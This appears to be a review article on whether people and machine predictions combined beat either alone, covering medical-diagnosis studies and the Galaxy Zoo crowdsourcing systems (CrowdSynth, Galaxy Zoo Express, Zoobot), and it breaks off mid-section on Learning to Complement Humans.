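# Whether people and machine predictions together beat either alone: evidence from crowdsourcing and medical diagnosis

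## What it means for a combination to beat both

Human–machine complementarity means that a person and a computer model working on the same question are more accurate together than either is alone. During training, the model adjusts itself using many examples with known answers, such as photographs of galaxies that people have already sorted by shape. It then predicts the answers for new examples. Much of the evidence comes from crowdsourcing, in which large numbers of volunteers or paid workers each label small items over the internet, and from medical diagnosis, in which doctors read scans, tissue slides or case histories.

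Combining people and models could beat either alone because they tend to make mistakes on different cases. A tired doctor may miss a faint shadow that a model detects, while the same model may misread a scan from an unfamiliar machine that the doctor reads easily. If someone knew which of the two to believe in each case, the combination would make fewer mistakes than either alone.

### Two standards of success

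A combination shows complementarity when it is more accurate than either the person or the machine alone. It shows augmentation when it is more accurate than the person alone, whether or not it beats the machine. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) draws the same distinction but calls complementarity "synergy". Telling the two apart requires measuring the accuracy of the person alone, the machine alone, and both together.

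One experiment shows why judging a combination requires the machine's own score as well as the human scores. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake and, in a separate task, identified birds in photographs. The machine was right 73% of the time on both tasks. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the machine's help. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with help. Going by the human scores alone, the reviews look like the bigger success, with a gain of 14 points against 9. But the machine alone did better on the reviews than the assisted people did, so only the bird task shows complementarity.

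Augmentation is an easy standard to meet when the machine is good. Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, point out that a person can meet it by copying a more accurate machine every time, which makes it unclear why the person is needed. Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, combinations beat the person alone but not the better of person and machine. Augmentation still matters where law or ethics requires a human decision. Complementarity is a relative standard. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, note that an unskilled person and an inaccurate model can meet it by being only slightly less inaccurate together than either is alone.

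### Fusion, routing and advice

There are several ways to put two judgements together, and they fail for different reasons.

Fusion uses a fixed or learned formula to merge a human judgement and a machine prediction made independently. For example, if a driver guesses that a trip will take 50 minutes and a navigation app estimates 40, averaging the two gives 45. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used a learned formula that gave more weight to more confident judgements. Human experts and language models each tried to tell the real summary of a neuroscience study from one with altered results. The models were more accurate than the experts, yet adding a human to any team of models raised the team's score. When the researchers removed confidence from the formula, adding a human no longer reliably helped.

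In routing, also called deferral or referral, a rule sends each case to a person or to the machine, or decides how many people look at it. For example, a spam filter might delete obvious junk and leave doubtful messages for the owner to sort. In simple routing, the person who receives a case doesn't see the machine's prediction.

In advice, the person sees the machine's prediction and makes the final decision, as when a spell-checker underlines a word and the writer chooses whether to change it. Advice can make the person's decisions worse. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models one way this could happen. A physician reads a patient's test results, then sees a machine prediction that draws on the same results and treats it as new evidence, so the physician counts the tests twice. In the model, a weak machine whose information partly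 overlaps with the physician's can lead to worse decisions than no machine at all.

### One hundred cases

Suppose a person and a machine answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. The person gets 80 right and the machine 85. How much they could gain by combining their answers depends on their error overlap, meaning how often they are both wrong on the same question. This overlap can't be calculated from the two scores alone.

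Suppose that out of 100 cases, the person and the machine are both right on 70, only the person is right on 10, only the machine is right on 15, and both are wrong on 5. At least one is right on 95 cases. This figure is called the oracle ceiling because an all-knowing referee who always picked the better answer would score 95. No method of choosing between the two answers can score higher.

The person and the machine disagree on 25 cases. A combination that keeps every answer they share starts with 70 right and gains one for each disagreement it settles correctly. The machine alone gets 85 right, so the combination must settle more than 15 of the 25 correctly to beat it. Tossing a coin for each disagreement would settle about 12 or 13 correctly, for a total of about 82, which is better than the person alone but worse than the machine alone.

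If the person and the machine still score 80 and 85 but are both right on 79 cases, the ceiling drops to 86. They then disagree on only 7 cases, and the combination has to get all 7 right to beat the machine by one case.

| | Both right on 70 | Both right on 79 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the person right | 10 | 1 |
| Only the machine right | 15 | 6 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 14 |
| Oracle ceiling | 95 | 86 |
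| Disagreements | 25 | 7 |
| Correct settlements needed to beat the machine | 16 | 7 |

If the errors were unrelated, the person and the machine would both be right on about 68 cases (80% of 85). The first pair is close to that number. In the second pair, the person makes most of the same mistakes as the machine, plus a few more.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) proved a general rule for when a combination beats both in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* When the machine is more accurate than the person and the combination keeps every answer they share, it beats both if and only if more than half of the final answers that side with the person against the machine are right. This is because each correct override adds one case to the machine's score and each mistaken override removes one. If the machine alone gets 85 cases right, 8 overrides raise the total to 87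 when 5 are correct and lower it to 83 when only 3 are.

### How much overlap there is, and who makes use of the rest

People and machines seem to overlap less on images than people do with each other. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) had people and image-recognition networks label the same noisy photographs and estimated how closely their confidence was correlated, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. Those networks are old designs, so the values may not hold for current models. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) reports a matching result for the ceiling, which rose more when a machine was paired with a person than with a second machine.

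Overlap can be low even when the person and the machine find the same kinds of case difficult. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) showed in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* that a combination can still beat both. For example, blurred scans might be harder for both but much harder for the person. It would then help to rely more on the machine for blurred scans and more on the person for the rest.

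Steyvers and Kumar distinguish two reasons a combination may fail to beat the machine. Either there was no room for improvement, as with the pair who are both right on 79, or there was room and the combination didn't use it.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that combining people with a model barely improved on the model alone, mostly because the combination rarely used the people's answer when only they were right. The study put 952 questions, on tasks from reading comprehension to spotting deceptive behaviour by an AI system, to paid lay raters and to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI language model. The raters' majority answer and the model's answer were both right on 41.0% of questions, only the model's on 27.9%, only the raters' on 8.9%, and neither on 22.2%. Choosing the right answer whenever either had it would therefore have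 scored 77.8%, against 68.9% for the model alone. A rule that turned to the raters when the model was less confident scored 69.3%, a gain too small for the study to distinguish from chance. The rule used the raters' answer on 9 of the 85 questions that only they got right, because the model was wrong but fairly confident on the other 76. Experts might well have added more than the lay raters did.

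Doctors can also waste the opportunity when a machine advises them. Campagner and colleagues reanalysed seven clinical studies in which doctors gave an answer, saw a machine's, and then decided. In three of the studies, the final decisions beat both the doctors' first answers and the machine's. In a study of knee scans, which used a simulated AI system, the radiologists' first answers were right 76% of the time and the machine's 80%. At least one of the two was right on about 95% of readings, which was the ceiling for choosing between them, but the final decisions were right only 77% of the time. Radiologist and machine disagreed on 507 readings, and the radiologists settled 248 of them correctly, slightly worse than chance. They usually kept their first answer, and changed their minds on only 46 of the 284 readings where they were wrong and the machine was right.

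The ceiling applies only to choosing between two answers, and a person who receives advice may settle on an answer that neither party gave at first. In a study of spinal X-rays in the same collection, the doctor's first answer and the machine's were both wrong on 14 readings, but the doctors ended up right on 10 of them. They also abandoned a shared correct answer 16 times. Averaging numerical estimates can also exceed the ceiling. If one party estimates 40, the other 60, and the truth is 50, the average beats both. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) reserves the word "complementarity" for results that improve on the better answer case by case. This test is much stricter than the usual comparison with the better party overall, and a rule that only picks between answers can never pass it.

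### Measures of accuracy

All these counts assume that someone knows the right answers. A study's reference standard is the answer it treats as correct and the procedure that produced that answer, such as a biopsy or an expert panel's verdict. If the panel makes the same mistake as the doctors being tested, the doctors' answer is scored as correct.

Accuracy, the share of right answers, can mislead when a disease is rare. If 10 patients in 100 have it, declaring everyone healthy is 90% accurate. Medical studies therefore usually report both sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that the reader calls diseased, and specificity, the share of healthy cases that the reader calls healthy. Declaring everyone healthy has a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero. A combination may raise one figure and lower the other, in which case whether it is better depends on how one weighs a missed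 disease against a false alarm.

Many studies use scores, such as a suspicion of cancer from 0 to 100, and summarise them by the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the chance that a random diseased case gets a higher score than a random healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. To turn the ranking into diagnoses, somebody has to choose the score above which a case counts as diseased.

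A combination can improve the AUC without reducing the number of wrong diagnoses. For example, a doctor might score 10 diseased and 90 healthy patients, and diagnose disease in anyone who scores above 50. Of the diseased patients, 8 get an 80 and 2 get a 10. Of the healthy patients, 81 get a 30 and 9 get a 60. That makes 2 missed diseases and 9 false alarms, or 11 wrong diagnoses, and an AUC of 0.80. After seeing a machine's prediction, the doctor raises the two missed patients from 10 to 45. They now rank above most healthy patients, so the AUC rises to 0.98, but they are still below the cut-off, so there are still 11 wrong diagnoses. The number of wrong diagnoses can also fall without changing the AUC, since moving the cut-off to 70 would remove all 9 false alarms but leave the ranking of patients the same.

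Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events occur. Among cases to which a well-calibrated model assigns a 70% chance of disease, about 70% have it. Good calibration does not guarantee that confidence is useful for deciding which cases to hand to a person. The machine that is right on 85 cases in 100 could report 85% confidence on every one and be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help identify the 15 it gets wrong. Xu and colleagues found something close to this on their deception questions, where the model's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones about as well as chance.

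### Saving labour

A combination can also be worth having if it is no more accurate than current practice but takes less work. If a machine can handle 60 of every 100 scans without changing the error rate, doctors have only 40 left to read. This claim differs from complementarity and requires evidence that accuracy has not fallen by more than a small margin and that doctors actually save time. Improving accuracy can also add work. Ferrario and colleagues observe that the usual definition of complementarity ignores both the size of a gain and the effort it requires, so a small gain that requires long deliberation over every case counts the same as a large one that requires no extra effort.

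## Galaxy Zoo: the 2012 system that combined volunteers with machine vision

CrowdSynth, an early system for combining people's judgements with a machine's, was designed mainly to save labour. In *Combining Human and Machine Intelligence in Large-scale Crowdsourcing*, Kamar, Hacker and Horvitz (2012) describe how it sorts galaxies by shape using online volunteers' votes and software measurements of the same images. The system uses fusion to merge the votes with the machine's prediction, and a form of routing to decide how many volunteers should look at each galaxy. It doesn't use advice, because the volunteers never see the machine's prediction.

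### Galaxy Zoo and the 80% rule

The volunteers came from Galaxy Zoo, a website that opened in 2007. The Sloan Digital Sky Survey had photographed nearly a million galaxies, and astronomers wanted to know which were spirals, with visible arms, and which were ellipticals, which look smooth and rounded. Software could not yet sort them well enough for research. According to the "Galaxy Zoo" section of *Bit by Bit*, an online book on social research, the Oxford graduate student Kevin Schawinski classified 50,000 of them himself in seven 12-hour days, about 5% of the total. He and the astronomer Chris Lintott then set up a site where anyone who passed a short quiz could help.

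Volunteers saw one image at a time and pressed one of six buttons: elliptical, clockwise spiral, anticlockwise spiral, other spiral (such as one seen edge-on), merger, or "star/don't know". Each galaxy received about 38 votes on average. Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues (2008), in *Galaxy Zoo*, put a galaxy in their "clean" catalogue only if at least 80% of its votes agreed.

Kamar and colleagues based their reference standard on the volunteers' votes, using only galaxies with at least 30 votes. If at least 80% of a galaxy's voters chose the same class, that class was the correct answer. Otherwise, the correct answer was "undecidable". For example, a galaxy with 50 votes counted as an elliptical if 40 people called it one, but as undecidable if only 39 did.

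"Undecidable" was probably the most common correct answer. In the 2008 catalogue, at least 80% of votes went to the same button for only about 255,000 of 893,212 objects when every vote counted equally. Simple majority voting did badly in the 2012 study because it always assigns a class, so it is wrong on every undecidable galaxy.

### Predicting the answer and the next vote

The dataset held over 34 million votes on 886,000 galaxies. It also held 453 image features for each galaxy, numbers that machine-vision software had extracted from the survey photographs. The features were available before anyone voted. Kamar and colleagues trained their models on 628,354 galaxies and kept 75,005 for validation and 112,887 for testing.

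The models also used features that built up as people voted. Some described the votes, such as how many had been cast, what share each class had and how evenly they were spread. Others described the voters, such as how long they spent on an image, how many galaxies they had classified and how often they had been correct before. A few combined the two, such as the vote of the volunteer with the best record.

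The system learned two kinds of model from this data. The answer model predicts the correct answer from the image and the votes so far. The vote model predicts which button the next volunteer will press, which the system needs in order to judge whether more votes are likely to change its answer.

Individual votes were hard to predict. The vote model was right 65% of the time once it had 15 or more votes, and it needed about 10 votes to do better than always guessing "elliptical".

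### Merging votes with the image

Two of the answer models that Kamar and colleagues tried use Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which new evidence should change a belief. They start from the machine's belief based on the image alone, then multiply in the probability of each vote. The simpler version is naive Bayes:

P(answer | image, votes) = P(answer | image) × P(vote 1 | answer, image) × P(vote 2 | answer, image) × … ÷ Z

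Here P(vote 1 | answer, image) is the chance that a volunteer would cast the first vote if that answer were correct, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all the answers add up to 1. The first term on the right comes from the machine, and the later terms come from the volunteers.

Suppose the image features suggest a 60% chance that a galaxy will end up as "elliptical" and a 40% chance that it will end up as "undecidable". Suppose also that volunteers press "elliptical" 90% of the time on galaxies that end up as "elliptical" and 50% of the time on those that end up as "undecidable". One "elliptical" vote gives 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 for "elliptical" and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 for "undecidable". Dividing 0.54 by the sum of the two, 0.74, gives a 73% chance of "elliptical", up from 60%.

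Naive Bayes treats the votes as independent of each other once the image and the answer are known, which is often wrong. For example, half of the undecidable galaxies might attract 70% "elliptical" votes and the other half 30%. The average is still 50%, but after several "elliptical" votes in a row, an undecidable galaxy is more likely to be one of the 70% kind, so another "elliptical" vote is more likely than the formula implies. After ten such votes, naive Bayes gives a 0.2% chance that the galaxy is undecidable. Allowing for the two kinds of undecidable galaxy raises this to 2.6%.

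The second version, the iterative Bayes update, allows for this by making the probability of each vote depend on the votes before it:

P(answer | image, votes) = P(answer | image) × P(vote 1 | answer, image) × P(vote 2 | answer, image, vote 1) × … ÷ Z

Kamar and colleagues also tried a third approach, which they called direct models. A direct model is a decision tree, a branching series of questions. The researchers trained it to predict an answer directly from all the image, vote and volunteer features, without multiplying anything.

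Both Bayes models were more accurate than the direct models when there were few votes. As votes came in, the direct models overtook them, reaching 95% accuracy at 45 votes. The researchers attribute this to the vote features becoming more predictive as votes accumulate. That is unsurprising given their definition of a correct answer, because once most of the votes are in, the leading class's share nearly determines whether it will finish above 80%. A decision tree can learn a cut-off on that share from hundreds of thousands of earlier galaxies. The Bayes models instead multiply about forty estimated probabilities, and small errors in each probably add up.

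Even 45 votes left some doubt because galaxies had anywhere from 30 to 95 votes in total and the answer model had no information about how many were still to come. Two galaxies whose first 30 votes were identical could end up with different correct answers.

Kamar and colleagues used the direct models in the rest of the system, although these models' predictions were noisier after a few votes than before any.

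### The value of one more vote

After every vote, the system decides whether to ask another volunteer or stop and give its best answer. The researchers described this as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of sequential choices in which each action brings a reward or a cost and leads to a new state with some probability. The state here is the image features plus every vote so far. Asking a volunteer costs one vote's price and leads to a new state, whose probability comes from the vote model. The calculation also includes the chance that no more volunteers will turn up. Stopping earns $1 if the answer is correct, including a correct "undecidable". The system can't observe the correct answer, so it values stopping at $1 times the probability that its best answer is right.

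Galaxy Zoo's volunteers were unpaid, so the price assigned to each vote represents their time, or the wages a site with paid workers would pay.

The value of information of another vote is the difference between two expected rewards:

value of information = value of asking − value of stopping now

The system asks another volunteer whenever the value of asking is greater than the value of stopping now. The value of asking includes everything that might follow, such as asking several more people and then stopping.

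For example, suppose the system gives a galaxy an 80% chance of ending up as "elliptical" and a 20% chance of "undecidable". Stopping now is worth 80 cents. One more vote wouldn't change the system's answer, whatever the volunteer said, so the system would be right just as often. Ten more votes could change it. In 75 cases out of 100, "elliptical" would then have a 96% chance of being right, and in the other 25, "undecidable" would have a 68% chance. The system would therefore be right in 72 + 17 = 89 cases out of 100.

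| Plan | Chance of being right | Expected net reward at half a cent a vote | Expected net reward at 1 cent a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop now | 80% | 80 cents | 80 cents |
| One more vote, then stop | 80% | 79.5 cents | 79 cents |
| Ten more votes, then stop | 89% | 84 cents | 79 cents |

Asking ten more people adds 9 cents to the expected reward. At half a cent a vote, this costs 5 cents, so it is worth 4 cents more than stopping. At 1 cent a vote, it costs 10 cents and isn't worth doing.

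### Looking far enough ahead

A system that considers only the next vote would stop asking for votes whenever one vote can't change its answer. This was a problem in Galaxy Zoo, where Kamar and colleagues found that even ten identical votes in a row would not change the system's answer on some galaxies. Kamar and Horvitz (2013) later reported in *Light at the End of the Tunnel* that methods that considered only the next vote did exactly as well as never asking anyone, because no single vote was ever informative enough to change the first prediction.

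The number of possible vote sequences grows too fast to solve this simply by looking further ahead. With six buttons to choose from, ten votes can produce over 60 million different sequences, and a galaxy could need up to 93 votes. The 2012 study tested looking 16 votes ahead and concluded that even this might be too short for many galaxies.

Kamar and colleagues sampled possible futures instead of listing them all. Their program draws the next vote at random using the vote model's probabilities, adds it to the history, and repeats this until the simulated galaxy has no votes left. It then draws a correct answer using the answer model's probabilities at that point, when the model has the most evidence. With that answer, the program can check whether stopping after each vote in the run would have earned the dollar. It generates 2,000 of these runs before it estimates the value of asking for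 another vote.

The two algorithms in the study use the same runs but give different estimates of the value of asking for more votes. Lower-bound sampling looks for the single stopping point that does best on average over all the runs, such as "stop after ten more votes". This underestimates the value of asking, because a real system could stop early on an easy galaxy and continue on a hard one. Upper-bound sampling uses the correct answer for each run to pick that run's best stopping point. This overestimates the value of asking, because a real system doesn't know the correct answer in advance.

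Take the same galaxy at 1 cent a vote, and suppose there are 100 simulated runs. In lower-bound sampling, the best fixed plan is worth 79 cents against 80 for stopping, so the system stops. Upper-bound sampling treats the runs differently:

- In 80 runs the correct answer is "elliptical", which the system already believes, so the best choice is to stop after one vote and keep 99 cents.
- In 17 runs the correct answer is "undecidable" and the system comes round to it at the tenth vote, which leaves 90 cents.
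- In the last 3 runs the system never reaches the correct answer, so the best it can do is lose 1 cent.

The average is about 94 cents, well above 80, so the system asks another volunteer.

The true value lies between the two estimates. If the models were accurate and the number of runs unlimited, lower-bound sampling would never collect a vote that wasn't worth having, though it could stop too early. Upper-bound sampling would never stop too early, but it could collect votes that weren't worth having. Both methods repeat the calculation after every real vote, so upper-bound sampling can correct its earlier overestimates. It stops once almost none of the simulated runs end in a different answer from the current one.

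### The test on 1,000 galaxies

Kamar and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 randomly chosen galaxies with a total of 44,350 votes. They replayed votes from Galaxy Zoo's records instead of running the system live. A correct answer always earned $1, while the price of a vote ranged from 0.01 to 10 cents. They compared the system with two simple policies, one that answered from the image alone and one that collected every available vote before answering.

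When votes cost little, upper-bound sampling earned more than any other method. It reached 95% accuracy with 23% of the votes (about 10 per galaxy instead of 44) and matched the accuracy of using every vote with 47% (about 21 per galaxy). Lower-bound sampling did worse at these prices because it underestimated the value of further votes.

When the cost per vote was high, no method achieved a higher net value than answering from the image alone. Upper-bound sampling still collected some votes, though fewer than one per galaxy on average, and its accuracy rose slightly, but the extra correct answers did not make up for the cost of the votes. The direct models were also noisy after only a few votes, which hurt every method at these costs.

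Upper-bound sampling beat the policy of collecting every vote, whatever the price per vote. At high prices that policy is very easy to beat, because 44 votes at 10 cents each cost $4.40 and the reward is at most $1.

The 2012 paper does not report how accurate the image-only policy was. Kamar and Horvitz give figures for the version they tested in 2013, also on 1,000 galaxies and 44,350 votes. Its answer model was right 88% of the time with no votes and 97.7% with all of them. These figures may not hold for the 2012 system, but they suggest why buying expensive votes was never worthwhile. If all the votes for a galaxy add about 10 percentage points of accuracy, they are worth about 10 cents, so collecting all 44 makes sense only if each costs less than about a fifth of a cent. The 2013 version needed 54% of the votes to match the accuracy of using them all.

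A second experiment in the 2012 study fixed the total number of votes instead of the price, and tested how best to spread them over the 1,000 galaxies. Galaxy Zoo itself picked a galaxy at random for each vote. Giving each vote to the galaxy where it had the highest value of information was more accurate than random selection for every number of votes, whichever sampling algorithm estimated the value. Accuracy levelled off at about 20,000 votes, a little under half of those available.

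It is harder to tell how much of the saving came from machine vision, because a system that used only votes could also save a lot by stopping once the result was certain. With 44 voters, for example, a class needs 36 votes to reach 80%. If the first 18 votes are split evenly between "elliptical" and "clockwise spiral", no class can reach 36 even with all 26 remaining votes, so the galaxy is certain to be undecidable.

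Kamar, Kapoor and Horvitz (2013), in *Lifelong Learning for Acquiring the Wisdom of the Crowd*, tested a system of roughly this kind, called CrowdExplorer. It used no image features, started without training data, and learned how people vote as it ran. On 1,000 galaxies, again with 44,350 votes in total, it reached 95% accuracy using 20% of the votes, slightly fewer than CrowdSynth had needed. The comparison is unfair because CrowdExplorer had access to both the 80% rule and the number of votes each galaxy would get, while CrowdSynth had access to neither. Still, most of the 2012 saving could have come from choosing when to stop collecting votes rather than from the images. Testing CrowdSynth without the image features would have settled this, but the 2012 paper doesn't report such a test.

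### The crowd as its own answer key

The CrowdSynth experiment could not have shown that people and machines together are more accurate than people alone, because it counted whatever the full set of volunteers decided as the correct answer. The full set was therefore right by definition. Kamar and colleagues acknowledge this in the CrowdExplorer paper, where they say the usual procedure of collecting every vote has "perfect accuracy". If CrowdSynth had detected a faint spiral arm that most volunteers missed and answered "spiral", the experiment would have scored it as wrong.

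The experiment measures how few votes a system needs to predict the crowd's verdict. This is useful because halving the votes needed would let the same volunteers classify about twice as many galaxies. The experiment also shows that the combination beats the machine alone, at least when votes are easy to get. But it can't establish complementarity, which would require the combination to be closer to the truth than the full crowd. The same limit applies to later Galaxy Zoo models that learned to reproduce the volunteers' votes.

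Whether the limit matters depends on how often the crowd is right. Kamar and colleagues argued that it usually is, because answers that reach 80% agreement among volunteers match expert opinion in more than 90% of cases. This figure comes from the 2008 study, which calculated its rates of agreement with professional astronomers mainly on galaxies where the volunteers agreed. In one comparison, professionals had classified 2,275 galaxies, but the calculation used only the 1,300 that had reached 80% agreement on Galaxy Zoo. In one case, the study did include galaxies that fell short of 80%. It took all 15,729 galaxies that a professional catalogue listed as elliptical and found that a majority of votes were for "elliptical" on about 90% of them. The volunteers therefore often leaned the right way even when they fell short of 80%. CrowdSynth's test did not count these majorities, because the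 correct answer for every galaxy short of 80% was "undecidable". The system earned its dollar on those galaxies by predicting that people would disagree, which is of little use to an astronomer who wants to know the galaxy's shape.

Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues (2010) called the 80% cut-off "somewhat arbitrary" in *Galaxy Zoo 1* and estimated the effects of other cut-offs, with all spirals merged into one class. Accepting any majority would classify every galaxy but get 19% of them wrong. Requiring 80% agreement would get 3% wrong and leave 60% unclassified, and requiring 95% would remove the errors but leave 88% unclassified. A different cut-off would have changed which answer counted as correct for many of CrowdSynth's galaxies.

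Lintott and colleagues warned in 2008 that "people can agree on a wrong classification". The main example is a spiral galaxy that is small, faint or far away. Its arms don't show up in the photograph, so nearly everyone calls it an elliptical. Adding more volunteers doesn't help, because repeated votes cancel out random slips, such as pressing the wrong button, but not a mistake that everyone makes for the same reason.

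### Correcting mistakes that the whole crowd makes

Kamar, Kapoor and Horvitz (2015) studied this problem in *Identifying and Accounting for Task-Dependent Bias in Crowdsourcing*, using data from the project's second phase. *Galaxy Zoo 2* (Willett, Lintott and colleagues, 2013) had published that data, which contained over 16 million classifications of 304,122 galaxies. For part of this collection, astronomers had corrected for known biases, producing a reference standard that differed from the raw votes. Kamar and colleagues studied about 91,000 of these galaxies, with 2.5 million votes in total and 52 image features per galaxy. They looked only at the first question volunteers answered, which was whether the object was smooth, had a disk, or was an artifact such as a flaw in the image.

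The majority vote of 20 volunteers disagreed with the reference standard on 23% of the galaxies. This is a poor score, since about 73% of the galaxies were disks and answering "disk" every time would have been wrong on only about 27%.

The method estimates how likely volunteers are to give each answer, depending on which answer is correct. For example, they might call a disk galaxy "smooth" 30% of the time. Earlier methods used one table of these probabilities, called a confusion matrix, for each volunteer or one for everybody. The new models let the matrix depend on the image features, so the chance of mistaking a disk for a smooth galaxy could be 10% for a large image and 70% for a small one. If most people call a small galaxy "smooth", the model can still calculate that it is probably a disk. The best version combined a matrix of this kind, shared by all volunteers, with a personal one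 for each volunteer, and gave more weight to the personal one for people who had cast many votes.

Using galaxies that had both votes and a reference answer, the models learned which features mislead people. In one run, the models were trained on 500 galaxies, all with reference answers, and tested on another 500. Majority voting classified 76% of the test galaxies correctly, and the best model classified 94% correctly. That model corrected three-quarters of the majority's mistakes and misclassified only one galaxy that the majority had classified correctly.

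Adding volunteers was much less effective. Going from 3 votes per galaxy to 20 improved majority voting by less than switching to the new models did. Several methods that ignored the image features became less accurate as the number of votes grew.

The advantage depended on having some reference answers to learn from, so the researchers used sets of 100 galaxies to test ways of choosing which ones to send to an expert. Picking the galaxy with the most uncertain prediction improved accuracy faster than picking at random.

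This is better evidence that a machine can improve on a crowd than the 2012 experiment was, because here the crowd could be wrong. But the reference standard was not fully independent of the method. Astronomers had produced it by adjusting the volunteers' votes according to features of each galaxy, after linking three of the 52 image features to significant bias. The model received all 52, so it succeeded partly by learning a correction that experts had already worked out by hand. Learning the correction automatically would save experts' time on a new project, but the result doesn't show how well either set of corrected classifications matches the galaxies' real shapes.

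The corrections also rest on an assumption. In the first phase of Galaxy Zoo, Lintott and colleagues assumed that among galaxies of the same true size and brightness, the proportion of spirals is the same at every distance. If the volunteers reported fewer spirals among distant galaxies, the researchers attributed the difference to poor images and adjusted the votes to match the nearby galaxies. This would also remove some of any real difference between near and distant galaxies, and it did not correct any bias that also affected the nearby ones.

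In the previous section's terms, the 2015 result is an augmentation of the crowd. Every method Kamar and colleagues compared used the volunteers' votes. They did not report the accuracy of a model trained only on the image features and reference answers, so the study can't show whether adding the volunteers' votes improves on such a model.

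## Later crowdsourcing: dividing the work and adding language models

Galaxy Zoo's later systems, unlike CrowdSynth, let the machine complete a galaxy's classification by itself. This saved more of the volunteers' time but made errors harder to catch.

### Letting the machine finish the easy galaxies

In *Integrating Human and Machine Intelligence in Galaxy Morphology Classification Tasks*, Beck, Scarlata and colleagues (2018) tested a system called Galaxy Zoo Express by replaying volunteers' votes from Galaxy Zoo 2, the project's second phase. They used only the answers to the first question, which they reduced to whether a galaxy was "featured", meaning that it had a disk or other visible structure.

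The system first makes better use of the votes by accounting for each volunteer's reliability, which it estimates from galaxies that experts have already classified. With each vote, it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that a new galaxy is featured. Reliable volunteers' votes change this probability the most, and a vote from someone who guesses at random doesn't change it at all. The system retires a galaxy (records an answer and stops collecting votes) once the probability goes above 99% or below 0.4%.

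The machine is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It uses five measurements of each galaxy, such as how concentrated the light is, and trains every night on the galaxies that volunteers have finished. After its accuracy levels off, it can retire any remaining galaxy for which it estimates a probability of being featured of at least 90% or at most 10%, while the rest stay with the volunteers.

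| | Days of voting | Galaxies retired | Votes used | Votes per galaxy | Agreement with the original majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted votes only | 92 | 226,124 | 2,298,772 | 10.2 | 95.7% |
| Weighted votes and random forest | 32 | 210,803 | 936,887 | 4.4 | 93.1% |

Beck and colleagues calculated that plain vote counting needs at least 35 votes per galaxy to reproduce the project's final answers 95% of the time. Galaxy Zoo Express used 4.4, so they estimated that it increased the classification rate by "at least a factor of 8". Beck's doctoral dissertation of the same title (2018), dated a month earlier, gives a factor of 11.4 for the same number of galaxies and days. On the lower estimate, weighting the human votes and stopping early cut the number needed per galaxy from 35 to about 10 without any machine predictions, and adding the random forest cut it by slightly more than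 half again, to 4.4.

Adding the random forest saved labour but lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, and the share of featured galaxies the system found fell from 99% to 94%. Both measures again used the volunteers' majority as the reference standard, but the machine classified 7,060 galaxies as featured that most volunteers had not. Beck and colleagues looked at several hundred of these and judged that most really were featured, often disks without spiral arms. They didn't check galaxies that only the volunteers had classified as featured, so it's still unclear whether the machine's classifications were better overall.

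Galaxy Zoo now uses a neural network called Zoobot, which predicts what share of volunteers would choose each answer. *Galaxy Zoo: Cosmic Dawn* (Pearson, Dickinson and colleagues, 2025) describes its use on images from the Subaru telescope in Hawaii. Volunteers first classified 16,671 galaxies without Zoobot, casting at least 40 votes on each. The researchers trained Zoobot on these votes and applied it to another 30,676 galaxies. If Zoobot predicted with 90% confidence that fewer than a fifth of volunteers would see features or a disk in a galaxy, the project stopped showing that galaxy to volunteers. The researchers retrained Zoobot every week on the new votes.

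Zoobot retired 77.8% of the second set early, including 528 galaxies that no volunteer had seen. The average number of votes per galaxy fell from 40 to 14, and volunteers saw fewer of the smooth galaxies that they tend to find dull. However, the retired galaxies are hard to check because they received an average of only 6 votes each, which is too few to measure the vote shares Zoobot was predicting.

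For Euclid, a European space telescope, the volunteers mainly supply training data. *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)* (2025) estimates that the full survey will include about 100 million suitable galaxies and that volunteers could label a few per cent of them at most. Nearly 10,000 volunteers labelled 114,000 galaxies. Most galaxies were shown to only five volunteers each, because the project preferred a wider variety of galaxies to more certain labels. According to *Exploring the detailed visual morphology of galaxies in clusters* (2026), the resulting catalogue gives Zoobot's predicted votes for 380,111 galaxies. For most of these predictions, people contributed only the labels that Zoobot learned from.

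Dividing the work could also affect how much volunteers do. In *A new Workflow for Human-AI Collaboration in Citizen Science*, Segal, Kamar and colleagues ran a live study with thousands of Galaxy Zoo volunteers. One version of the site showed people the galaxies for which a human answer was most informative, along with messages about working with the machine. Its users were more productive than those on the ordinary site, and their work was no worse. However, volunteers chose which version to use, so the new one may have attracted keener people.

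### Training a model to cover for people's weaknesses

In all these systems, the model is trained to be as accurate as possible by itself, and a separate rule determines when to involve people. In *Learning to Complement Humans*, Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020) instead trained the model and the rule together. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel had taken a similar approach in *Predict Responsibly* (2018). They trained a model to either answer a case or pass it to a human decision-maker, taking into account that person's likely errors.

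Wilder and colleagues' simpler version minimises this quantity, averaged over the training cases:

loss = ℓ(correct answer, q × person's answer + (1 − q) × model's prediction) + c × q

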